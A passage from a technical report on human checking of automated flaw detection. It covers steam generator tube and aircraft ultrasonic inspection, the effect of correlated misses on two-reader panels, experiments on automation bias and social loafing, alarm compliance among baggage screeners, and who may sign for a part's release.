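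The NRC addressed the notice to holders of operating licences and reminded them that their technical specifications require inspections aimed at finding any type of flaw that might meet the repair criteria. The notice imposed no new requirement, and it did not shift this duty to the software vendors or the analysts. NRC's *Requirements for Steam Generator Tube Inspections* (2004), a generic letter, was also addressed to licence holders, and in it the agency read the inspection requirements together with its quality-assurance rules. A licensee can buy two programs and hire two teams, but it is still responsible for making them work together.

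### Panel arithmetic

An illustrative calculation shows how much protection a second reader gives. Suppose each of two readers misses 10% of true defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both readers always miss the same defects. If each reader misses 10% of defects and the correlation is 0.3, both miss the same defect in 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 3.7% of cases.

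This correlation can arise even if the readers never speak to each other. Suppose one defect in ten is hard to see, and each reader misses 59% of the hard defects but only 4.5% of the others. Each reader misses about 10% of all defects, but both miss about 3.7%, nearly all of them hard ones. Readers may also be less careful if they know a colleague is checking the same data, which would raise their individual miss rates as well.

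The resolution analyst is another source of misses. In the next table, which covers 1,000 true defects, this analyst accepts every defect that both readers call but dismisses 20% of those that only one reader calls.

| Correlation of misses | Both readers call it | Only one calls it | Neither calls it | Missed after resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 180 | 10 | 46 (4.6%) |
| 0.3 | 837 | 126 | 37 | 62 (6.2%) |
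| 0.6 | 864 | 72 | 64 | 78 (7.8%) |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100 (10%) |

With independent readers, the resolver causes 36 of the 46 misses. A more independent second program would do little for this panel unless the resolver also became more careful. With a correlation of 0.6, the resolver causes only 14 of the 78 misses, and greater independence would help much more.

If the resolver wrongly dismisses half of the true defects that only one reader calls, the panel misses 10% of defects, the same as one reader alone, however correlated the two readers' misses are. The second reader then costs money without improving detection, although the panel may still remove more false calls.

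### When two programs share a blind spot

Two different programs can still miss the same flaws. If one analyst sets both voltage thresholds too high, both programs will miss a weak signal. An error in a shared landmark table could also make both apply the wrong rules. Argonne describes having another qualified analyst approve changes to the settings. That may catch a careless change, but it does not make the two programs' thresholds independent.

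Two learned models could have a similar problem, even with different network designs, if developers train both on the same collection of cracks and it lacks examples of a rare kind of wear. EPRI's definition of independence, as Argonne reports it, concerns the type of algorithm. For learned models, the definition would also need to cover the training data and probably the labels, since two models trained on one expert's labels can repeat the same mistakes.

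If both programs are qualified on the same database, they may also detect every flaw in it yet both miss a type that it leaves out. A plant can check for shared misses by testing both programs on new flaws, but it needs a lot of them. In a trial with 100 flaws where each program misses 10%, both would miss the same flaw about once on average if their misses were independent, and about four times if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. Chance variation could easily hide that difference.

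Using people for both analyses does not guarantee independence either. At Comanche Peak Unit 1, the primary and secondary bobbin analyses both missed several cracks on the outside of tubes. Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data* reports that the plant found them "fortuitously", because it had done a more comprehensive examination while looking for a leak.

Sometimes the weakness that analysts share is in the measurement itself. At Palo Verde Unit 2 in 2004, a leaking tube gave an unusual dent signal, but neither a bobbin nor a rotating probe gave conclusive evidence of a hole. A pressure test confirmed the leak, according to the NRC notice that Costello (2004) forwarded to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another analyst reading the same eddy-current data would have had the same difficulty, so at least one analyst needs different data to catch such flaws.

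### Who may delete a call

Someone has to remove false calls, and the plant has to decide when that person may do so and on what evidence. If two independent readers each wrongly flagged 44% of sound dents, together they would flag 69%. If nobody could delete calls, the plant would have to send the rotating probe to most of the sound dents.

Deleting calls before the comparison is especially harmful. As an invented example, suppose two independent programs each miss 10% of defects, and the analyst reviewing each program wrongly rejects 20% of its correct flags. Each team then misses 28% of defects, and both teams miss the same 7.8%. If a resolver then dismisses 20% of the true defects that only one team reported, the panel misses about 16%. One program would miss only 10% if the plant followed up all its flags, so a panel of three people and two programs can detect fewer defects than one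 of its programs alone.

A sensible rule would let the reviewing analyst recommend rejecting a flag without removing it from the comparison. If only one program flags a location, the resolver would see the flag and the analyst's reason for rejecting it. The resolver could then order a rotating-probe examination, but could not dismiss the flag just because the other program had reported nothing. Where the rotating probe is unreliable, such as at dents, a second person could approve deleting the flag.

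The plant could also keep rejected flags from earlier inspections and show them to the resolver. At Braidwood, comparing the 2009 signal with the 2007 signal alone would have shown little growth, but a history of three flags at the same place, two of them rejected without further examination, would have been much harder to dismiss. Framatome's AIDA offers comparison with historical data, which could help if it keeps rejected flags as well as accepted ones.

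### Randomised evidence from breast screening

The best randomised evidence on replacing one of two readers comes from medicine. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and normally two radiologists read only those with the highest risk scores while one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the software's marks. The trial tests whether software can replace some second readings, but its results apply only partly to steam generators. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software advised the radiologists and determined how many would read each one, rather than providing an independent analysis. The software's developers also had large collections of images with known cancers, while serious tube flaws are rare and new kinds can appear as a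 plant ages. MASAI did not test an arrangement in which software performs both analyses and people see only what it flags.

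## Experiments on people who check an automated aid

The Braidwood analysts who rejected correct flags showed disuse of the aid. The opposite error, misuse, often comes from automation bias, a tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An inspector may overlook a crack because the software did not report it (an error of omission), or accept a false call or a wrong size because the software reported it (an error of commission).

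The 97.5% detection rate for inspector and model together in the weld example was calculated without allowing for disuse or automation bias. Experiments can show how common each is.

### Seventy trainees and seven planted errors

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) is a doctoral dissertation published by BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. Bertović first asked developers of inspections for spent-fuel canisters which steps carried the most risk. They rated eddy-current testing as less risky than other methods because they trusted the software that evaluates its data. She then gave 70 trainees a set of software results to check, to find out what happens when such software makes a mistake.

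Each trainee received seven eddy-current images of canister welds, in which colour showed signal strength. The images contained 36 indications from real defects. Each image came with a report listing the position and size of every indication the software had supposedly found. Bertović had in fact prepared the reports and planted seven errors in them: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false calls. The reports described the other 31 indications correctly.

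After half an hour of training, the trainees had to check whether the software had found and measured everything correctly. To check a size, they zoomed in on the indication, drew an outline around the pixels above a set threshold and measured the outline. Bertović told half of them that the software was almost always right and the other half that it was not always right, although everyone received the same reports.

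The researcher counted the planted errors that each trainee accepted and the correct entries that each one changed to incorrect ones. Usable screen recordings from 44 people showed how often they zoomed in and measured. She excluded two trainees who had got nearly every size wrong, which left 68.

On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the three omissions, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false calls. These averages add up to 3.79 of the seven errors, or 54%, although Bertović describes this as almost half. Every trainee accepted at least one error.

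About 71% of trainees also changed at least one size that the software had got right, and 15% rejected at least one correct indication. Misuse and disuse were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.09), so trainees who often overruled the software were no better at catching its errors. Forty-one of the 68 trainees accepted at least two planted errors and also changed or rejected at least one correct entry.

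| | Software's report | After a trainee's check (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Indications detected | 91% | 94% |
| Detected indications with the correct size | 94% | 86% |
| Missed indications | 3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.8 |
| False calls | 2 | 1.5 |

The check therefore improved detection a little but made sizing worse. The average trainee corrected about one of the two wrong sizes and introduced nearly four new sizing errors. Acceptance criteria often depend on size, so a wrong measurement can keep a dangerous flaw in service.

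### Why they accepted errors and changed correct results

Bertović links misuse to a lack of checking. Of the recorded trainees, 57% zoomed in on all 36 indications and 39% measured them all. The 17 who accepted two or three omissions had zoomed in and measured less often than the 27 who accepted one or none. Part of this difference comes from how she counted checks, because a trainee who discovers a missing indication will naturally zoom in on it. But this affects only three of the 38 places she counted, so the effect is probably small.

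Checking did not always help. Trainees who accepted several wrong sizes or false calls had measured about as often as those who accepted few. Some may have measured an indication, got a different result and kept the software's figure anyway, or failed to register the difference. Trainees who described themselves as less willing to take risks accepted an average of 2.4 of these four errors, compared with 1.7 for the others. Cautious people may feel that overruling the software is riskier than accepting its result.

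Bertović thinks the disuse more likely came from mistakes in measuring than from distrust. The trainees had to include pixels that touched side by side or one above the other and leave out those that touched only diagonally. They also had to enter the peak signal in the right cell of a spreadsheet for it to calculate the correct threshold. A mistake in either step produces a wrong size that looks like disagreement with the software. Trainees who rejected real indications may have taken them for signals from the screws used to lift the canister lid. If she is right, a plant would gain more from requiring a second measurement whenever the inspector's size differs from the software's than from teaching inspectors to trust the software.

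Bertović's description of the software's reliability did not affect how the trainees rated it. They encountered its first error early, at the second, fourth or tenth indication. Trainees who noticed an error among the first seven indications accepted an average of 2.9 planted errors in all, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed one later. Seeing the software fail early may have made the first group more careful, but part of the gap arises because anyone who overlooked the first error had already accepted one.

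### What trainees and a simulated aid cannot show

The experiment had no group that worked without software, so it cannot show how many of the three omitted indications the trainees would have missed anyway, or how much of the misuse the software caused. Bertović relied on earlier experiments for that comparison. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave experienced readers 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The software marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and left nine unmarked. Readers found fewer of the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers with the software than without it. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, non-pilots with an imperfect aid had a detection rate of 59%, against 97% for those without one.

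Trainees understand why a missed defect matters, which makes them better subjects than ordinary students. But these trainees had never evaluated this kind of data, which initial training in nondestructive testing doesn't cover because each inspection company uses its own software. Experienced analysts would probably make fewer measuring mistakes, so the 71% of trainees who changed a correct size are little evidence of how often analysts would do the same.

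Experience may not protect against misuse of an aid. Bertović cites research by Mosier and colleagues in which the more experience professional pilots had, the less likely they were to notice what an aid had failed to report.

The simulated aid was wrong on 18% of the items, and people used it for an hour or two. Good software makes far fewer mistakes, and its users may come to trust it over months. Analysts' trust in the screening model at Ringhals changed with use. Misuse could therefore be more common in practice than among the trainees. A real aid's errors would also probably resemble each other. Bertović expects a badly chosen sensitivity setting to produce mostly misses or mostly false calls, and a learned model may repeatedly miss one kind of flaw. An inspector could learn to recognise such a pattern, but this would be hard with the simulated aid, which made seven errors of three kinds.

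### When another person also checks

Adding a second person is a common safeguard against one inspector's misuse of an automated aid. But people may try less hard if they know someone else is doing the same job, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In early rope-pulling experiments, groups of two pulled 7% below their combined individual strength, and groups of eight pulled 51% below it. In a later experiment, people also pulled less hard when they were alone but believed others were pulling with them, so poor coordination does not fully explain the loss.

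In the same dissertation, Bertović tested whether this happens in inspection. Twenty-nine people, mostly trainees, looked for 37 indications in 20 ultrasonic images of a copper canister. They did the task twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work after them. She found no significant difference between the two conditions. On average, participants missed one indication each time and sized five or six incorrectly. With only 29 people, she could easily have overlooked a small effect.

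A separate group of 55 people checked results that supposedly came from another inspector. Bertović told about half of them that this inspector had long experience and expected that half to check less carefully, but they did not. The checkers found more indications than the supposed inspector and removed most of the false calls, though they made just as many sizing errors.

The poor quality of the work they checked probably explains this result. Bertović had meant to plant nine errors, but a later computer check found 13, because some of the sizes supplied as correct were wrong. About a third of the inspector's work was faulty, so the checkers soon had reason to doubt it. They rated their own performance above his, whatever she had told them about his experience. People often work harder to make up for a weak partner, and these checkers seem to have done so. A checker has less reason to make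 this effort when the inspector or software is very reliable.

The conditions also differed from those at work. The trainees were anonymous, whereas inspectors sign their reports. Anonymity usually encourages loafing, so the absence of loafing here is somewhat reassuring. But the trainees found the task interesting and knew that it concerned nuclear waste, so they may have been more motivated than an inspector on the tenth night shift of an outage.

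Other researchers did find loafing among people monitoring automation. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues in 2013, people who believed a partner was also monitoring the system checked it less often, which raised their risk of missing an unexpected failure. The effect shrank when they expected someone to record their individual performance and report it to them. Skitka and colleagues found in a flight simulation that two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching an aid's errors.

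In practice, a second check is often far from independent. German nuclear standards require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to perform and evaluate manual ultrasonic tests independently, but the two inspectors often know each other. Specialists told Bertović that in other industries a supervisor may review only the report sheet, which omits any defect the inspector did not write down. She recommends that the checker not know who did the first inspection or what it found.

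### Marking a suspect area or diverting the bag

Experiments in airport baggage screening have used professional screeners. They look at X-ray images of cabin bags, and detection software can help them in two ways. It can draw a frame around a suspect area and let the screener decide whether the bag needs a search, or it can divert every bag that raises an alarm to a colleague, who searches it. Screeners inspect the image in both cases, but they can't dismiss the alarm in the second.

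Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared unaided screening with software that only marked bags and software that diverted them, using screeners from two international airports. Screeners and software together detected more when the software diverted bags than when it only marked them. Diversion produced slightly more false alarms, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable for an airport. Screeners with less than a year of service gained more from the software than experienced ones.

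Diversion did better because screeners sometimes dismiss true alarms. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports that how often they do so depends on the share of alarms that are true. In the experiment, 122 professional screeners each used one of three simulated detectors, which marked suspect areas. The figures are in *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the group's research centre in Zurich.

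| Simulated detector | Alarms on targets | Alarms on bags without a target | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High detection, many false alarms | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Moderate detection, few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Low detection, few false alarms | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The two detectors with few false alarms had the same false-alarm rate, yet screeners acted on 48% of the alarms from one and 32% from the other. Screeners acted more often when a larger share of a detector's alarms were true, and that share also depends on how many targets the detector finds and how common targets are. A plant that tracks only the false-alarm rate could therefore misjudge how its analysts will respond to alarms.

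Low compliance can be correct, since a perfect screener acts on exactly 30% of alarms if 30% are true. But with the most sensitive detector, these screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to recognise. Screener and detector together therefore found fewer of these targets than the detector would have found alone. Dismissing true alarms in this way is often called the cry-wolf effect. The screeners still acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, and they cleared so many false alarms that the combined false-alarm rate was about the same with all three detectors.

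In the weld example, 18 of the model's 116 flags are real cracks, or 16%, which is a lower share than for any of the three detectors. The share would be lower still in a plant with fewer cracks. Weld analysts have more time than screeners, so they may not dismiss flags at the same rate. But the same pressure to dismiss flags existed at Braidwood, where undamaged tubes produced many false flags.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms if fewer than half of them are true. CASRA is more specific and advises searching every bag that sets off an alarm. Computer simulations suggest that an airport could do this without more staff if 5% of bags set off an alarm, but that it would be impractical at 20%.

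A plant could similarly require a follow-up examination for every flag, so that analysts could not dismiss one from the screen. In the weld example, this would mean 98 unnecessary examinations. That may be tolerable when the follow-up is another pass with a probe, but it is harder to justify near a reactor. German plants already avoid collecting data twice there, partly to limit inspectors' radiation doses.

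Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of an image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed results from 99. (Huegli is the Hügli of the 2020 experiment.) In one group, every wrong mark appeared on an image that had a real target elsewhere. This group missed more targets of one type than screeners whose software made only ordinary false alarms. They all knew that marks could be in the wrong place, and they had practised on 66 images with feedback after each one.

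A weld analyst might have the same problem if a model marks a harmless echo from the edge of the part while a crack lies elsewhere in the scan. A follow-up rule would not help if the examination covered only the marked spot. The plant would also have to require a complete reading of the scan, which an advisory arrangement is supposed to provide.

Experts placed the marks by hand in the 2025 experiment, so it shows how professionals respond to wrong marks, but not which wrong marks a learned model would make. The screeners also had only 15 seconds per image.

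### Less choice, less felt responsibility

Diverting a bag takes a decision away from the screener. People may also feel less responsible for the outcome when machines leave them fewer decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me*, using a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online, without selecting for expertise in flying drones, and analysed the answers of 274.

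Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. In every flight the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. For some participants, simulated AI support blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action remained available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that each participant experienced a failure. Participants then rated, from one to seven, how far they agreed with statements about responsibility.

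People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference among those three groups, so two options seem to have been enough for people to feel that the decision was theirs. People with one option also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it.

The restriction improved decisions only when it left a single action. With two or four actions left, participants chose no more accurately than with six. The experiment therefore offers designers no easy compromise between improving decisions and keeping a human responsible. The simulated support was perfectly accurate until the last flight. A real system would sometimes block the right action, so the restriction would cause accidents as well as prevent them.

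Participants' judgements of the developer did not differ between groups. The abstract reports no change in how responsible people considered the AI, but the results section reports a statistically significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

Faas and colleagues measured only what participants felt, and an employer can still blame a person who felt she had no choice. The researchers warn that such overseers may become scapegoats. They also warn against choices that exist only in name. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

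With a sample like this, it is uncertain whether the drone result carries over to inspectors. If it does, an inspector who supervises the model may feel responsible only for the positions it flagged. Making her sign for the whole weld would not necessarily make her more careful. Bertović describes research in which accountability changed how students used an automated aid but had no such effect on professional pilots.

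### Training people to disagree with a machine

Much of the evidence on training that Bertović cites comes from laboratory experiments outside inspection. It supports practice on known machine errors more strongly than simple warnings. Telling people that an aid can fail did little to reduce automation bias. But in a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues, people who experienced failures while training for a process-control task checked the aid more often afterwards. The trainees' measurements showed that more checking does not guarantee that people find more errors. The screeners in the 2025 experiment had practised with feedback on a detector that made the same kinds of mistake as in the test, but wrong marks still distracted them.

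Bertović recommends teaching inspectors how aids can fail. For a screening model, training could use scans in which the model missed a known crack or flagged a harmless feature that looks like one. The qualification trial would supply good examples, but ENIQ reserves that dataset for qualification, so a plant would need others. The exercises should also include many correct results, or trainees may learn to distrust the model in general instead of learning where it is weak. Bertović also cites research suggesting that people use automation more appropriately if they know how it works and why it might err.

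Airports routinely test screeners with software that projects recorded images of prohibited articles into the images of real bags. This lets employers measure how well each screener detects the articles, and it makes targets less rare. The NRC's suggestion of a "Judas" tube would apply the same method to steam generators. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 flags and one is a real flaw. If the plant adds ten flags from known flaws, 11 of 110 are real, and the share rises from 1% to 10%. The baggage experiments suggest that this should make analysts less inclined to dismiss flags, but those experiments varied the detector and did not test planted items. The plant must also remove the planted flaws from its records before anyone decides what to do about the tubes.

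The argument for regular unaided work is that skilled people can find targets a machine misses. In the 2020 baggage experiment, screeners who worked with the weaker detectors still found most of the targets they could recognise well by themselves, including many on which the detector raised no alarm. An analyst who loses this ability can no longer compensate for a model's misses. CASRA cites several studies showing that screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain good detection, which supports continued practice. The experiments on aids lasted no more than a couple of hours, so they could not measure how skill declines over months. Scheduling unaided readings is therefore a sensible precaution, but these experiments do not establish how often to do it.

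Feedback has more direct support. Manzey and colleagues observed that it reduced loafing, and Bertović cites an experiment from 2000 in which combining several kinds of feedback about an aid's performance reduced disuse. In both cases, people could learn soon afterwards whether they or the aid had been right. Inspectors often can't, because nobody knows exactly which flaws a part contains without cutting it up, and an analyst who wrongly dismisses a flag may hear about it years later or never. Prompt feedback therefore has to come mainly from planted flaws and test blocks, where somebody already knows the answer.

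## Aircraft structures and engines: three levels of automation and one signature

Planted flaws can test models as well as people. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of dividing the analysis of ultrasonic scans between models and a human operator. The researchers, most of them at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, scanned two carbon-fibre parts in which the aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems had embedded 36 artificial defects. Spirit also funded part of the work.

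Carbon-fibre parts consist of thin layers of fibre in plastic. The layers can separate (delamination), pores can form, and foreign objects can get trapped between the layers. In aircraft factories a robot usually moves the ultrasonic probe, but a person still reads the data. She starts with the C-scan, a map of the part seen from above, and opens the B-scans, which are cross-sections, wherever the map looks suspicious. For the wing cover of a midsize airliner, the scan takes about 40 minutes. Reading the data takes about another 40 minutes if the part is sound, and can take an additional hour or more if it isn't.

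### What the models do and what the operator does

The team used three models. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, searches the C-scan for defects. An autoencoder compresses each B-scan and rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on defect-free material, it rebuilds defects badly, and a large error marks the cross-section as suspect. The third model, 3-DUSSS, is by far the slowest. It works through the full three-dimensional data, predicts each value from earlier ones and flags points that differ too much from the prediction.

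Tunukovic and colleagues describe the operator's role at each level but do not say who signs, so the last column of this table is inferred from who examines what.

| Study level | Models | Operator | What remains for sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator assistance | Mark suspect areas | Examines all the data and decides | The operator can sign for the whole reading |
| 2: partial automation | Two models search the data; areas both mark count as defects, and areas neither marks pass | Examines areas that only one model marks | The operator can sign for the disputed areas; someone else must answer for the rest |
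| 3: high automation | A third model settles the disagreements | Monitors the system and can override it | Possibly nobody has read the data, so the signature depends on the approval of the models and the procedure |

Level 1 is advisory and Level 2 is supervisory. The researchers also call the operator's role at Level 3 supervisory, but detection at that level is autonomous unless she intervenes. They also define a Level 4, in which a single model makes every decision. They regard it as a long-term ideal and did not test it, but they note that most academic papers on inspection models in effect evaluate Level 4, because those papers report only the model's scores.

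### Thirty-six defects and no false calls

At Level 3 the system found all 36 defects and made no false calls. The table combines the results for the two parts, a stepped plate with 24 defects and a stiffened panel with 12.

| System | Defects found (of 36) | False calls | Computing time, plate | Computing time, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 36 | 4 | 0.22 s | 0.55 s |
| Autoencoder alone | 33 | 7 | 2.28 s | 2.34 s |
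| 3-DUSSS alone | 36 | 9 | 221 s | 380 s |
| All three at Level 3 | 36 | 0 | 94 s | 57 s |

The panel is larger than the plate but took less time at Level 3, because 3-DUSSS resolved five disagreements on the panel and nine on the plate. The times cover only the models' computation, not the scan or any work by the operator. Nobody timed a person reading these two parts, but the researchers cite 40 minutes as typical for a part about twice the size.

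They report that using several models improved the F1 score by up to 17.2%. F1 combines two other measures:

precision = true detections / all detections

recall = true detections / all defects present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the test defects that a model finds, so it estimates the probability of detection. The 17.2% appears to be the percentage-point gap between a perfect 1.000 and the worst single result, the 0.828 that 3-DUSSS scored on the panel. The gain over the object detector was 4 points on the plate and about 8 on the panel. The object detector alone had already found every defect, in under a second per part, so the other two models only removed four false calls.

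F1 is also a poor way to choose a model for safety-critical work because it penalises a false call as heavily as a missed defect. On the panel, 3-DUSSS found all 12 defects and made five false calls. A model that missed three of the 12 and made no false calls would have scored higher, at 0.857.

The 36 defects were not a random sample of those the factory produces. Twenty-four were polymer squares of the same size, and the researchers chose one setting so that the software would not exclude defects up to 20 by 10 mm, the size of the largest inserts. Had the sample been random, finding all 36 would have supported a claim of about 92% detection with 95% confidence.

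At least 28 of the inserts covered 36 mm² or less. Spirit allows delaminations of 60 to 500 mm², depending on location. The inserts were therefore a demanding test of detection, but an inspector could have accepted most of them if they had been real delaminations. The experiment did not compare defects with acceptance limits at any level, so it automated detection but not disposition.

### When the models agree and are wrong

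At Levels 2 and 3, an area passes if neither the object detector nor the autoencoder marks it. The operator doesn't see it, and 3-DUSSS never processes it. The arrangement therefore depends on the detector and the autoencoder missing different defects.

In this test, the autoencoder missed three defects, and the object detector found all three. But before either model receives the data, a program removes the echo from the back wall of the part. Inspectors use that echo to recognise porosity, because pores weaken it. Both models could therefore miss the same porous area, and it would pass because they agreed. The third model, 3-DUSSS, learned from data that include the back wall, but it runs only where the other two disagree. The test parts contained no porosity, and the researchers leave porosity for future work.

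Running 3-DUSSS on everything would close part of this gap. On the plate it would take 221 seconds instead of 94, a small increase compared with the 40 minutes that manual reading takes. The added time grows with the size of the part, though, and somebody would have to deal with the extra false calls.

The researchers chose 3-DUSSS to settle disagreements between the other two models because they expected high precision from it, yet alone it made more false calls than either of them. It worked well in this role because its false calls rarely coincided with theirs, and Level 3 accepts a disputed defect only if 3-DUSSS also reports it. This rule can also discard real defects. Suppose each of the three models independently misses 10% of defects. The first two then both miss 1%, and 3-DUSSS rejects another 1.8% that only one of them found, for a total of 2.8%. At Level 2, if an operator dismissed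 20% of the disputed defects, as the resolver did in the steam generator example, the total would be 4.6%. Replacing the operator with 3-DUSSS improves detection only if 3-DUSSS rejects fewer real defects than the operator does.

The study can't show which would reject fewer, because it tested only the models, not inspectors working with them. At Level 2, an operator would have received 14 disputed areas, of which three (21%) were real defects. The results list no missed defects at this level, which assumes that she would recognise all three. But in the baggage experiments, screeners dismissed many true alarms even though a larger share of their alarms were real. The researchers rate Level 1 as riskier than a good manual reading because of misuse and disuse. They also expect it to speed up the analysis, but did not time anyone using it.

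### Why the US Air Force keeps inspectors

*Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (Lindgren, 2023) describes a more cautious approach at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force uses inspection trial results to calculate the risk that an aircraft will fail, so it needs statistical limits on how well an inspection performs. The US military handbook for such trials requires at least 60 flaws if inspectors record only hits and misses, or 40 if they also use the strength of the signal. The Strathclyde parts had too few flaws to meet either minimum.

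Lindgren is more interested in the largest flaw an inspection could miss than in the smallest it can find. In one study, researchers trained a neural network on between 50 and 14,000 artificial data points with varying amounts of noise. More data and less noise reduced the average error. But with small training sets, some results were far from the average even when the data had no noise. In an aircraft inspection, such an outlier could be a large crack that the model fails to report.

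Inspection data rarely include enough flaws to avoid this problem, because the Air Force repairs or replaces a structure before many cracks accumulate. Simulation can supply more examples. In *Automated Ultrasound Data Processing for Defect Detection and Characterisation Through Machine Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the same Strathclyde project, Tunukovic reports training object detectors entirely on simulated data. Lindgren accepts simulated data only if engineers have validated the simulation against real measurements, which is a large task. Even in a simple fastened joint between two metal sheets, up to 22 factors can affect the signal, such as a tilted hole or a shim between the layers.

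He gives inspectors two jobs that he does not expect a model to do reliably. They deal with unusual indications, which a model tends to miss if they were rare in its training data. They also check the quality of the data, because a slightly tilted coil or a worn ultrasonic probe can change the signal from a flaw.

In the Strathclyde scans, the autoencoder missed one 5 mm defect because neighbouring passes of the probe did not overlap enough and captured only part of it. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the scan. The object detector still found the defect, but no model could have found it if it had lain entirely in a gap between passes. A person or a separate program has to check that the scan covers the whole part before anyone relies on a clean result.

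The Air Force laboratory combines learned models with hand-written rules and physical simulations. For carbon-fibre wing and fuselage skins, its software relies mainly on rules that imitate an inspector's steps. The software marks features that appear to exceed the rejection limits, and a trained inspector makes the final decision. Lindgren reports that this greatly speeds up inspection but gives no figures.

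### Cracks in the C-130 wing

The laboratory's longest-running example is an ultrasonic inspection for cracks in a wing spar of the C-130 transport aircraft, which the Air Force began using in 2004. Holes and fasteners in the spar produce echoes that resemble those of cracks. Developers refined the software's decisions using more than 2,000 inspection opportunities on pieces of retired structure and on mock-ups. They then measured the method's probability of detection in a full trial before the Air Force adopted it.

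According to Lindgren, who worked on the project, contractors' field teams collected the data and made sure it was good enough for the software to analyse. The software identified suspected cracks, and an engineer specialising in nondestructive testing decided whether each one was real. The Air Force's engineers then decided what to do about the confirmed cracks, including whether a wing needed repair.

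The developers, including John Aldrin, first wanted the software to make every call and show a red or green light. People asked why whenever it showed red, so the developers added explanations. They also added warnings about poor data, for instance that the signal from a hole was too weak and the team should increase the gain and scan again. They trained inspectors to review the software's calls because some combinations of structure and fastener occasionally produced false calls.

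This was still screening, because the field teams reviewed all the data but only for quality, and the engineer received only what the software flagged. Lindgren's argument for keeping people to handle rare indications therefore applies only partly to his own example.

### Who may sign

Interpreting a scan is only one of the decisions involved in releasing an aircraft part. The manufacturer of a new part, like those in the Strathclyde study, holds a production approval from its aviation authority and must show that the part conforms to the approved design. Authorised staff can certify this on a release document (Form 8130-3 in the United States, Form 1 in the European Union). The inspector's report is part of the evidence for that certification.

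Part 43 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations lists who may approve an aircraft or component for return to service, including certificated mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers and airlines. The person approving the work signs the maintenance record and adds a certificate number, and the signature covers only the work performed. At a repair station in the United States, the person who signs must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. US airlines must also have a second person inspect certain critical work, and only senior managers responsible for inspection may overrule that inspector. Letting software cancel the inspector's finding would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

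In the European Union, certifying staff issue a certificate of release to service on behalf of an approved maintenance organisation. They must first verify that the organisation has done the work properly and that no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. If a model discards the signal from a crack and nobody reviews it, the person who signs doesn't know about the crack. She can sign honestly, provided the approved procedure allowed the model to interpret the signal. The organisation has to follow the manufacturer's instructions or another method that the authority accepts, so it can't introduce such a model just because it performed well in a trial.

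Separate standards, NAS 410 in the United States and EN 4179 in Europe, set closely matching requirements for the people who read the data. An employer certifies an inspector in a particular method, such as ultrasonics or eddy currents, after classroom training, supervised experience, and written and practical examinations. Inspectors must also pass vision tests and renew their certification at least every five years. A Level 2 inspector can set up the equipment, carry out the test and accept or reject a part against written criteria. A Level 3 inspector can also approve procedures. These levels grade people, as the Roman numerals do at Los Alamos. Neither certificate alone entitles its holder to release an aircraft.

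If a factory used the Strathclyde system at its highest tested level, a Level 2 inspector could truthfully sign that she had run the approved procedure, but not that she had evaluated the data. Much of the judgement would move to the Level 3 inspector who approved the procedure and to whoever chose the models' thresholds. Tunukovic and colleagues note that operators are not trained to adjust such models, but suggest that letting them fine-tune the settings could build trust at Level 1. Two operators might then inspect the same part differently, so a factory would do better to keep such experiments away from the approved version.

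Mechanics inspect the inside of an engine with a borescope, a thin camera that lets them see the blades without dismantling the engine. European guidance does not count this as nondestructive testing, so EN 4179 certification isn't compulsory, but the maintenance organisation must train the people who interpret the images and assess their competence. Suppliers already sell software for this work. In Aviation Week's *How AI Developments Could Aid Engine Inspections*, the head of the Amsterdam company Aiir Innovations says aviation businesses are increasingly using its software. The same release rules apply to an engine whether or not software marked the damage first.

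### The European regulator's levels

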